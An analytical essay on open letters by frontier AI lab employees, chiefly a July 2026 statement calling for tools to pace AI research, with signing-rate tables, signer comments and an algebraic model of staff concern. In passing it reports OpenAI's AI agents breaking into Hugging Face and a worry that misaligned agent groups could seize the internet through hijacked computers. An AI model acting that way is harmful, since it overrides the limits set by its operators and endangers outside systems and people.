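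An OpenAI employee well known online as "roon" appears on the list under that name. In a post that thezvi reproduces, roon recounts signing with a real name, which the organisers replaced with the pseudonym because they thought it was cooler. So somebody was handling at least some of the entries individually and knew who was behind this one, but it doesn't follow that anybody checked the other thousand.

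The most prominent signatures can be trusted as genuine, because Anthropic publicly confirmed that its chief executive and several co-founders had signed. For the anonymous signatures, which numbered 267 on the first day (24% of the total), readers must rely entirely on the organisers' checks.

The website's heading describes the signers as employees of frontier AI companies, which is slightly imprecise. The list also includes a consultant to Anthropic, a researcher at the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, and staff of Microsoft, Amazon and several start-ups. However, all but 18 of the first 1,134 signers gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta as their employer.

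### Counts and signing rates

The best breakdown comes from akrolsmir's plain-text copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, made on 28 July. AI researcher Andrew Trask calculated signing rates that evening using LinkedIn headcounts, and thezvi reproduces them. The table combines the breakdown with Trask's rates. The anonymous shares are approximate and based on a count of the anonymous entries in the copy.

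| Employer | Signers in the 28 July copy | Share anonymous | Trask's count of signers | LinkedIn headcount | Trask's signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | about 24% | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 18% | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | about 35% | 199 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | about 17% | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| Others | 18 | about 17% | not counted | not counted | not counted |

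The total kept rising for a few days. Le360 gave 1,273 on 30 July, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August, the latest exact figure. The later signers included Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist and now at Safe Superintelligence. About 86% of the 1,324 had signed by the end of the first day, so most must have heard about the statement at work or from friends before it was in the news. By contrast, most of the superintelligence statement's few lab signers seem to have signed after its launch.

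Trask's rates seem to be the only published ones, and they are rough. He counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name. This counts some people twice, such as an engineer whose entry reads "Google DeepMind, Google", and can also pick up comments that mention a company. Together, his three totals are 41 higher than those in akrolsmir's copy, although people who signed later that evening may account for part of the difference. Using the copy's figures hardly changes the rates, which become 9.6% at Anthropic, 3.2% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google.

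The Google rate has a more serious problem, because the signers come from all of Google and the headcount covers only Google DeepMind. One signer, for example, is a security chief at Google Cloud who deals with media and entertainment companies. Most of the others list their employer only as Google, so the list alone doesn't show how many work at Google DeepMind. If half of the 191 signers worked outside Google DeepMind, the signing rate inside it would be about 0.9%.

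The LinkedIn headcounts are also flawed, because they can include people who left a company without updating their profiles, and they miss employees who have no profile. They cover sales, recruitment and operations as well as research, so the signing rates among technical staff may be considerably higher. thezvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed.

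Meta is missing from Trask's calculation. Its 62 signers are a tiny fraction of the company's employees, most of whom don't work on frontier AI, and the size of its AI teams is uncertain.

The fullest version of the extinction statement has 108 names from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and this statement has roughly ten times as many. The count rose because the companies became much larger. Anthropic, for example, grew about 35-fold in three years. Rough estimates show no similar increase in the share of staff who signed. About 9% of Anthropic's staff signed the extinction statement and 9.8% signed this one. At OpenAI the rate fell from about 5% to 3.3%, and at Google DeepMind it probably fell as well.

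This comparison also has limits, because the 2023 names accumulated over 16 months and the 2026 names over a single day, and because the Center for AI Safety published only signatures that met its bar for prominence. Still, the figure of "more than 1,000 employees" does not by itself show that concern has risen sharply across the labs since 2023.

### Beyond the safety teams

The list shows more about who signed than about what share of employees did. Many safety researchers signed, as one would expect. They include people whose views were already known, such as Jan Leike, Evan Hubinger, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah, as well as William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, two former OpenAI employees who signed the right-to-warn letter and now work at Anthropic.

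The signers who build the models are more interesting. At least six of the OpenAI signers in akrolsmir's copy have job titles that mention pretraining, including the lead for pretraining systems. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, also signed. Other signers work on reinforcement learning, inference (running a finished model for users), data pipelines, hardware and robotics. Boris Cherny runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool and the product most directly involved in automating the company's research.

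These people see the automation of AI research firsthand. Joseph wrote in a comment that Anthropic's models do more of the work every month, including writing infrastructure, optimising code, and designing and analysing experiments. This has "drastically altered" how his team works, and he isn't sure whether the acceleration will level off. Such testimony is good evidence that research is speeding up, but weaker evidence that the speed is dangerous, because people who train models have no special authority on that question.

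Some signers have little to do with research. At least eight work in sales, and others include recruiters, a lawyer, an economist, a designer, a content producer at Meta, and an engineer in Meta's virtual-reality headset division.

The mix of safety staff and other employees is hard to quantify, because most signers from Anthropic and OpenAI give either no title or just "Member of Technical Staff", which covers both alignment researchers and people who write mobile apps. Meta's signers provide the best evidence, since most of them described their jobs. Of the roughly 43 who signed by name with a title, about 15 mention safety, security, alignment or something similar. Some of the plain "research scientists" may also work on safety, but it seems likely that at least half of Meta's named signers work on something else.

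### When the employer agrees

Employees had less to fear from signing this statement than from signing most others about AI risk. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer had signed it, as had Meta's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic said it supported the statement. OpenAI wrote that the world may at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to contribute to work on the tools for doing so. According to Axios, Sam Altman told reporters in Washington that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Axios' later *AI's manifesto war* (2026) attributes that help to OpenAI's researchers, which might mean that a few employees joined in the drafting or that the company had a say over the text.

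Signing was especially safe for Anthropic employees because they were endorsing company policy. On 4 June, Anthropic had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It argued then that the world lacked the tools to pace the acceleration deliberately, and the July signers wrote almost exactly the same thing.

The signing rate was highest at Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed and which had taken the position first, and lower at Google, which had not replied to CNN's request for comment the day after publication. One would expect this order if an employer's attitude affects who signs. But Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, and it has half as many employees as OpenAI, so news of the statement spreads more easily. OpenAI endorsed the statement too but had a third of Anthropic's rate, so endorsement evidently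 can't explain all of the differences.

The public endorsements also could not have influenced the many people who signed before the companies commented, though those people may have known from internal discussions that their bosses approved.

About 35% of the Google signers withheld their names, roughly twice the share at OpenAI. That would make sense if people feel safer signing publicly when their company has backed the text. But only about 17% of the Meta signers were anonymous, even though Meta's chief executive was openly hostile to tighter control of AI. Perhaps the nervous people at Meta did not sign at all. The figure could also be due to chance, since Meta had only ten or eleven anonymous signers.

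Meta's 62 signers are the nearest equivalent to the 37 lab employees who backed SB 1047 against their employers' wishes. On the day the statement came out, Mark Zuckerberg complained that the discussion of AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers had some protection because Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, also signed. Those who signed before publication may not have expected Zuckerberg to attack the idea that day. Still, 62 is a large number for a company that had two signers on the extinction statement and, by the Future of Life Institute's later count, none on the superintelligence statement.

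It also helped that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. One signer at Meta called the break-in "a clear and undeniable warning sign".

### From fear for survival to an option in reserve

Seventy of the first 1,134 signers left a public comment in *Pacing the Frontier*. The comments show that the signers agree on little beyond the request itself.

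Some signatories are frightened. The best known of their comments is Leo Gao's comparison with a runaway nuclear chain reaction. An operations manager at Anthropic said that the industry aims to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to keep them under control, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do". David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make catastrophe much more likely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thinks the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Gao and Clyde want a slowdown, which is more than the statement requests. Carroll argues only for having the option, and Scholz called the proposal "highly reasonable" as it stands.

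Other signatories want the tools to exist but hope that nobody uses them. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the current pace is dangerous yet, but considers the option to slow down "a no-brainer". Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who is also a vice president at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed and potentially extreme". She thinks governments may never need it, but could not safely invent it during a crisis. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good. He signed because he would prefer anyone who tries it anyway to have studied the problem first.

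A few signers were clearly reluctant. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated AI research is the right thing to pace, and he hopes the government won't get excessive powers. His colleague Joseph Krisciunas called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he distrusts both regulatory capture and governments with powerful technology. Lauren Deason of Meta wants much more clarity about what "pace" means. Grace Atwood of Anthropic takes slowing down to mean moving more of the industry's effort into safety rather than reducing the pace of research, a definition that many other signers would reject.

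Some signers worried mainly about things other than losing control of AI. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic listed risks to safety, jobs, democracy and the environment, and asked for binding regulation now. The Google Cloud security chief objected to capital markets shaping the technology. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the most advanced models' security abilities, but worried that even moderately capable ones could attack hospitals and schools around the clock.

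Fewer than ten of the 70 comments refer to extinction, survival or existential risk. This is weak evidence of how many signers fear extinction, because people who write in public next to their employer's name tend to be careful, and a commenter who mentions "catastrophic" harm may have extinction in mind. The commenters are also only 6% of the signers, and probably have the strongest opinions. Two anonymous comments give some idea of what people leave out when they use their names. One commenter, from Anthropic, was terrified that outsiders take talk of AI's capabilities for marketing, when the debate inside the companies is whether AI will advance itself beyond human control "in two years or four". The other, from Google, wanted their children to live full lives and not be "wiped out", even if the risk is very low. A signer who fears extinction may therefore still think it unlikely.

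### Is the statement too soft?

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, went through the statement clause by clause in a critique that thezvi reproduces. He was glad that the statement existed but thought it was "still softpedaling". He found the opening sentence, which says that a better future is possible but not guaranteed, absurd given how much danger the experts see. He said they disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed in this way about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring.

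He also objected to the remedies, because he doubts that security measures or oversight would restrain an AI system that was rapidly improving itself. He would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

Soares suspects that ordinary readers will take "address emerging risks" to refer to AI models that hack companies, while many signers mean machines that could replace humanity. If he is right, outsiders can't tell from the list which risk a signer had in mind, though that is what they would most like to learn from it.

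thezvi agrees with much of this and still defends the drafting. He prefers Soares's sentence, but thinks the word "stop" would have cost a lot of signatures. The vagueness about risks was deliberate, in his view, and security measures are necessary even if they aren't sufficient. He also reads the reference to existing government monitoring differently. To Soares it looked like an attempt to pretend that the labs have things under control. To thezvi it was a way of pitching the request to the White House as an extension of its own policy.

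As political strategy, thezvi's defence is persuasive, since a stronger statement with 200 names might well have achieved less. But every concession that brought in another signer also made the signatures harder to interpret. Under Soares's wording, Hadfield's and Clyde's comments would be impossible to reconcile, or at least one of the two men would have had to think harder before signing.

### Zuckerberg's opposition

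Zuckerberg objected that controls on AI would concentrate it in too few hands. According to Semafor, he argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions". He told The New York Times that tight control would mean "abandoning our values". He proposes spreading access widely instead, so that no small group of companies and governments controls the future.

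The signers had not asked for anyone to restrict access, and several share Zuckerberg's worry. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would centralise control and leave people worse off. He signed for that reason, because a mechanism that governments improvise during a crisis is likely to be bad. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warned that rules covering only public models would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that few people can examine. Zuckerberg could reply that any tool strong enough to slow the whole industry gives enormous power to whoever holds it, however carefully people design it. The statement does not address that objection because it leaves the design open.

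In September, Zuckerberg made a different argument, which contradicts the signers more directly. He said that market forces and competition would push companies to make their models safe (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported his view that safety is up to each company. The signers believe almost the reverse, that competition prevents a company from being as careful as it would like. Ethan Perez of Anthropic, for instance, described safety teams having to sprint every few months to prevent new risks.

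Both could be partly right. Customers punish a company whose product embarrasses or robs them, so competition rewards some kinds of safety. It is less obvious that they would pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. The signers have direct experience of competitive pressure, but so does Zuckerberg, who also runs a lab.

### Could the leading companies just stop?

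Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web also reports two other objections. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. Other critics suspected, as critics had with the extinction statement, that leading firms were protecting their position by presenting a competitive move as caution.

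Sinofsky's remark has some force against Amodei, who runs a company, but almost none against a software engineer, who can only resign. The signers answer that stopping alone would hand the lead to somebody less careful. This argument is familiar, and convenient for anybody who wants to carry on, but it isn't obviously wrong. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI also both mentioned antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree to do, so the companies cannot coordinate in some ways without the government's help.

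The signers asked for an international effort because of Catalini's question. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought the United States and China would be enough to start with. Some signers are as worried about China as Catalini is. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed but insisted that the United States keep its edge and not slow down while its competitors advance.

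The suspicion that companies want to protect their lead is harder to dismiss. If everybody slows at once, the companies in front stay in front. Amodei later wrote that a coordinated strategy would let frontier developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a sensible way to get companies to agree, but it is also what the critics feared. However, OpenAI signed a letter that same summer, organised by Microsoft, in support of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison describes the letter as an argument against government limits on such models. A company that wanted only to shut out smaller rivals would be unlikely to have signed it. Anthropic did not sign, so it is more exposed to the charge.

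A commercial motive among company leaders would not explain why the staff signed. An employee trying to protect the value of company shares would not normally describe the industry's main project as suicidal.

### What has happened since July

Axios reported on 2 August that Altman had talked with the White House about building the tools. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, linked the statement to his proposed bill for an AI "kill switch".

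The largest change came from one of the signers, Amodei (2026), who wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September that companies must now improve their models more slowly. In July he had asked only for the means to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if as badly misaligned, could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

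He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

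Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. This step makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not slow anything. Amodei left the limits on speed to the steps that depend on other companies and governments. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting model training. He still thinks the six-month pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

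Leaders of some of the other large AI companies soon joined the call for a slowdown, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Zuckerberg still opposed an industry-wide slowdown in late September, though he accepted that individual firms could pause over safety concerns, as The Express Tribune reported in *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

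An employee who signed in July had therefore endorsed less than Amodei was demanding by September. Nobody appears to have asked the July signers whether they supported his September plan. Some, like Clyde and Gao, already wanted what it called for, but Hadfield had written that the pace was not yet dangerous, and Sawyer that pacing might backfire, so it would be a mistake to count all of the signers as supporters.

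Some of the listed affiliations are also out of date. Jacob Coxon signed as an employee of Anthropic and resigned in September. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni signed as employees of OpenAI, which had dismissed them by early October.

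## Staff letters on matters other than catastrophe

Just under 10% of Anthropic's employees signed the pacing statement, as did smaller shares of employees at OpenAI and Google. Comparing these rates with those for staff letters on other subjects helps in judging whether they are low. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed a letter in November 2023, after their chief executive lost his job. In February 2026, about 2% of OpenAI's employees signed one opposing the use of their models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

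### The November 2023 letter

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the company, so they didn't need the investors' consent. They told the public little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid". By Sunday, Microsoft, the company's largest backer, had offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him. On Monday, employees wrote to the board that they might accept the offer unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned.

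About 500 people, including several executives, signed the letter at first, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). By the afternoon, more than 700 had signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives 747 out of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. Other counts from that week differ by a few names. By comparison, about 5% of OpenAI's staff signed the extinction statement in 16 months.

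FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes the signers as telling the directors, "Your actions have made it obvious that you are incapable of overseeing OpenAI." They were more careful about their own plans, writing only that they "may choose to" leave. Altman was back within five days of his dismissal, so it is unknown how many of them would have left.

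### Shares and social pressure

Many employees were about to become rich by selling their shares. The investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The offer was due to close at the start of December, and employees had not yet been paid. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. One employee later told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO", but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake" (quoted in DailyAI, *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*).

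Each signature on the threat to leave also gave the remaining employees another reason to sign, because if most of the staff went to Microsoft, anyone who stayed would own shares in a company with few employees left. Letters about AI risk don't create this pressure, since an OpenAI engineer who ignored the extinction statement lost nothing when a colleague signed it.

Wccftech, also drawing on Business Insider, reported that most of the signers did not want to work at Microsoft and would have lost valuable perks by moving there. A former employee described the threat as "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". An employee who expected the bluff to work risked little by signing, and could take Microsoft's offer if it failed.

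Some employees also told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, later said that many had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Staff also spent a weekend pressing Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and another of the directors behind the dismissal, to change sides. He then apologised and signed a letter demanding that the board resign.

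Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, was one of the few who refused to sign the letter. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he agreed that the board should go but objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it. He too recalled pressure to sign. OpenAI fired him some months later for allegedly leaking information. He says the company questioned him beforehand about his loyalty and his actions during the dispute, and told him it fired him rather than just warning him because he had sent the board a memo about weak security. This is only his side of the story, and it doesn't show that OpenAI fired him for not signing.

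thezvi argues that if employees signed to protect themselves, the near-unanimous result is "meaningless" as a measure of support. That goes a little too far. The first 500 signers could not yet see a list with almost everyone on it, though a friend or a manager may have asked them to sign. They already made up about 65% of the company, so support for the letter was probably widespread before a missing name became conspicuous. The difference between 65% and 97% is harder to interpret, because by Monday afternoon refusing meant joining a very small group that had declined to ask for the boss's return.

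The share sale can't explain everything either. Employees had watched the board remove a successful chief executive without a proper explanation, and many of them admired him. Competitors were trying to recruit them, and customers were looking for other suppliers. An employee with no shares could have signed to keep the company from collapsing.

### Safety and the fight over the board

The letter was not a vote on safety, and it doesn't show that nearly everyone at OpenAI preferred growth to caution. It can look that way because the nonprofit board existed so that somebody could put OpenAI's mission, to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, ahead of profit. When the directors used that power, 97% of the staff told them to leave.

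But the directors had not asked the staff to make that choice. They did not publicly say that they had fired Altman over safety, and Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive they appointed, denied that a disagreement about safety was the reason. Toner accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, but only in May 2024, six months after the staff signed. Given what the staff knew in November, an employee who was terrified of AI could have thought the dismissal reckless. If the whole staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have built the same systems without a nonprofit board above them.

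Only 23 employees, about 3% of OpenAI's staff, had not signed the letter by Monday night. If more employees than that were worried about catastrophe, some of them must have signed. Sutskever, for example, signed it and had also signed the extinction statement in May. The letter therefore can't be used to estimate how many employees were worried.

The letter is better evidence of how the staff saw the board. Most were willing, at least on paper, to force out the only body with the authority to overrule the company's managers, and they signed before learning why it had acted. A future board that wanted to stop a dangerous project would have reason to worry about that, though it might do better if it explained its decision and no share sale was a few weeks away.

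In May 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound* (Goldman, 2024) contrasted the "model of unity" of six months earlier with a new round of departures and questions about safety. Sutskever and Jan Leike were among those who left.

The nonprofit's control came up again in 2025, when OpenAI planned to restructure. In April, 12 former employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Fortune reported that several of them then joined legal scholars and others in an open letter against the restructuring.

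### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The department threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over private industry, or to label it a "supply-chain risk". Meanwhile, the department was negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

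Employees of those two companies responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing what Anthropic had refused. They wrote that the department was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers of the extinction statement had also wanted to create common knowledge, but these employees had a more immediate use for it, because each company's leaders could hold out more easily if they knew that the other's staff were also urging refusal.

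The number of signers depends heavily on the day. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) counted more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI on the evening of Thursday 26 February. Lee (2026), in Business Insider, gave 176 and 47 on Friday. *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) reported 573 and 93 by Saturday, so the total had tripled in about a day. Later counts are rounded and combine the two companies. Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, reported nearly 900 signers on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported nearly a thousand.

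The organisers said that they were not affiliated with any AI company or political group and that they verified every signature. Roughly half of the signers were anonymous when the total was a little over 450, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. That is about twice the anonymous share on the pacing statement, which makes sense because the February signers were publicly opposing a government department that was threatening one AI company and negotiating with their own.

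Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, so its 573 signers were 0.3% of the workforce. Even if all of them had worked at Google DeepMind, they would have been less than 6% of its staff by LinkedIn's July headcount. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, according to a figure published in March 2026, so about 2% of its staff signed. If the later signers split between the companies in the same proportions, a final total of 1,000 would raise the rates to about 0.5% and 3%.

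OpenAI's headcount is uncertain. Axios reported only that it was "fewer than 10,000", and LinkedIn's July figure was more than 9,000. If LinkedIn's figure was too high, the signing rate calculated from it for the pacing statement was too low.

The 99.7% of Google's staff who did not sign were probably not all comfortable with Google's models choosing whom to kill. Some must have supported the department, and others may have trusted their leaders to refuse, but most of Google's workforce does not work on AI or defence contracts.

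Some employees objected in other ways. The Decoder reported that more than 100 of Google's AI staff wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, supported Anthropic in court after the government carried out its threat to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's negotiations collapsed. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, resigned over the deal, an objection that a count of signatures doesn't include. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

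Signing such a letter doesn't require believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. A signer might care about civil liberties, oppose war, distrust the administration or think that current models make too many mistakes to be given weapons. An employee who fears extinction might refuse to sign because they want the armed forces to have the best models available.

### Ordinary rates for staff petitions

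Two other recent petitions about AI drew similarly small shares of large workforces. Paoli (2025), in *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*, reported that more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees signed a letter in late 2025 warning that the company's approach to AI would damage democracy, jobs and the planet. In April 2026, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to reject classified military work. According to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*, more than 20 of them were directors, vice presidents or senior researchers at Google DeepMind.

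| Letter | Signers | Approximate workforce | Signing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinstating Altman (November 2023) | 747 | 770 | 97% |
| OpenAI, "We Will Not Be Divided" (28 February 2026) | 93 | 4,500 | 2% |
| Google, "We Will Not Be Divided" (28 February 2026) | 573 | 187,000 | 0.3% |
| Google, classified military work (April 2026) | more than 560 | 187,000 | 0.3% |
| Amazon, AI strategy (late 2025) | more than 1,000 | over 1 million | less than 0.1% |

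Amazon's rate is artificially low because most of its employees work in warehouses and delivery, and the letter probably never reached them. Even the best-known protest of this kind involved a small minority of staff. In 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google's parent company then had about 85,000 employees, so 4,000 signatures would have been less than 5%. Google still let the contract expire, partly because of the objections.

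By these standards, the signing rates for the pacing statement are not low, and Anthropic's is very high. Unlike the Maven protesters, Anthropic's employees had their chief executive's support, so the comparison somewhat favors them. But a rate of 2% or 3% is about what one would expect from a staff petition on a serious subject when the signers have nothing to gain personally.

The rates also don't measure a fixed willingness to sign letters at each company. At OpenAI, the July pacing statement eventually had 394 signers, according to Korbak and colleagues, about four times as many as "We Will Not Be Divided" had on 28 February. At Google, the February letter had three times as many signers as the pacing statement had on its first day. The pacing statement seems to have circulated mainly among people who work on AI, while an engineer anywhere in Google could have views on military contracts,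 and people there had argued about them since Maven. OpenAI had endorsed the pacing statement but signed the deal with the Pentagon. The two letters could lead readers to opposite conclusions about which company's staff were more worried about AI.

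## How signature counts relate to the share of staff who are concerned

Between 2023 and 2026, the share of a frontier lab's staff who signed a letter on AI risk ranged from less than 0.1% to almost 10%. The table shows what the signers of each letter wanted, how many of them worked at a frontier lab, and what position their employers took. The last column is a rough judgement of what a typical signer stood to lose.

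| Letter | Request | Current lab signers | Signing rate | Employers' stance | Likely cost of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Halt training beyond GPT-4 for six months | No reliable count | Unknown | OpenAI's chief executive declined to sign | Moderate |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | 110 by October 2024, including a few who had left | Anthropic 9%, OpenAI 5%, Google DeepMind 3–6% | Three chief executives signed, but Meta's leaders did not | Low, except at Meta |
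| Right-to-warn letter, June 2024 | Let staff raise concerns about risk | 5, four of them anonymous | OpenAI 0.5% at most | The signers were criticising their employers | High |
| SB 1047 letter, September 2024 | Sign a state safety bill into law | 37 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, with no count for Anthropic | OpenAI and Google DeepMind 1–2% each | OpenAI opposed the bill, Google and Meta raised concerns, Anthropic leaned in favour | Moderate, but low at Anthropic |
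| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | 15 | About 0.1% across three labs | No leader of these labs signed | Moderate |
| Pacing statement, July 2026 | Develop tools to pace automated AI research | 1,116 on the first day | Anthropic 9.8%, OpenAI 3.3%, Google 1.9% | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, Meta's chief executive objected | Low, except at Meta |

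Employees signed at the highest rates when the text restricted nobody and their employers agreed with it. None of these rates is a direct measure of the share of staff who are concerned, but algebra shows what would have to be true for that share to be small or large.

### From a signing rate to a share of staff

Let c be the share of a company's staff who are concerned, p the chance that a concerned employee signs, and q the chance that an unconcerned one does. The signing rate r is then

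r = c·p + (1 − c)·q

Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are concerned about AI risk, and 20% of them sign a letter about it, along with 2% of the other 700. The letter gets 60 signatures from concerned employees and 14 from unconcerned ones, so 7.4% of the staff sign it, although 30% are concerned.

Here, "concerned" means that an employee thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is serious enough to warrant action. A stricter definition, such as expecting at least a 10% chance of human extinction, would lower c. It would also raise q, because mildly worried signers would count as unconcerned.

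The chance p that a concerned employee signs depends on whether they see the letter, whether they like the text and whether they fear the consequences. Because p is an average across the company, the chance can range from high among senior researchers to close to zero in a distant sales office.

In the simplest case, no unconcerned employee signs, so q is zero and c is r divided by p. The next table applies this formula to Andrew Trask's signing rates for the pacing statement, which thezvi reproduces.

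| Chance that a concerned employee signs | Share concerned at Anthropic | Share concerned at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.8% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 20% | 7% |
| 20% | 49% | 17% |
| 10% | 98% | 33% |
| 5% | Impossible (196%) | 66% |

The same number of signatures could come from a company where one employee in ten is worried or from one where nearly everyone is. If no unconcerned employees sign (q = 0), the share of staff who are concerned must be at least the signing rate. At Anthropic, the probability that a concerned employee signs (p) must then be at least 9.8%, since a lower p would require more concerned employees than the company has staff.

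Anthropic's signature rate is three times OpenAI's, but the share of staff who are concerned could be the same at both companies. If it were 49% at each, the observed rates would result from 20% of concerned staff signing at Anthropic and about 7% at OpenAI. That difference is plausible because Anthropic is smaller and its chief executive signed.

Part of the gap may also come from LinkedIn's headcount for OpenAI, which was more than twice a figure published in March. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees in July, its signing rate was 7%, and p would only have to differ by a factor of 1.4.

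### When unconcerned people sign

Some people who signed the pacing statement were not very worried, such as Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic and Danny Sawyer of Google. Whether they count as concerned depends on the definition, but it would be surprising if nobody among more than 1,000 signers fell outside it. So q is probably above zero, and the equation becomes

c = (r − q) / (p − q)

provided that concerned people are more likely to sign than unconcerned ones.

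Even a small q changes the estimate a lot when the signing rate is low. With p at 20%, raising q from zero to 2% cuts the estimated share of concerned staff from 49% to 43% at Anthropic, but from 17% to 7% at OpenAI. Most OpenAI employees are unconcerned in this scenario, so the 2% of them who sign make up more than half of the company's signers.

The minimum share of staff who must be concerned also falls as q, the share of unconcerned staff who sign, rises. If q is zero, at least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff and 3.3% of OpenAI's must be concerned. If q is 2%, those minimums drop to 8% and 1.3%. If q were 3.3% at OpenAI, the number of signatures would be consistent with nobody there being concerned. We know that some staff are concerned because Leo Gao and David Clyde of OpenAI wrote publicly that they are afraid, but in this case the number of signatures adds no further evidence.

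A better way to get a lower bound would be to ask the signers whether they are concerned. If 80% of Anthropic's signers were, at least 7.8% of its staff would be, whatever p and q are. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews with signers of the pause letter show that such a survey is practical, although it wouldn't count concerned people who didn't sign. Estimating p would require asking a sample of the whole staff about their views and whether they had signed.

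### From 15 signatures to more than 1,000

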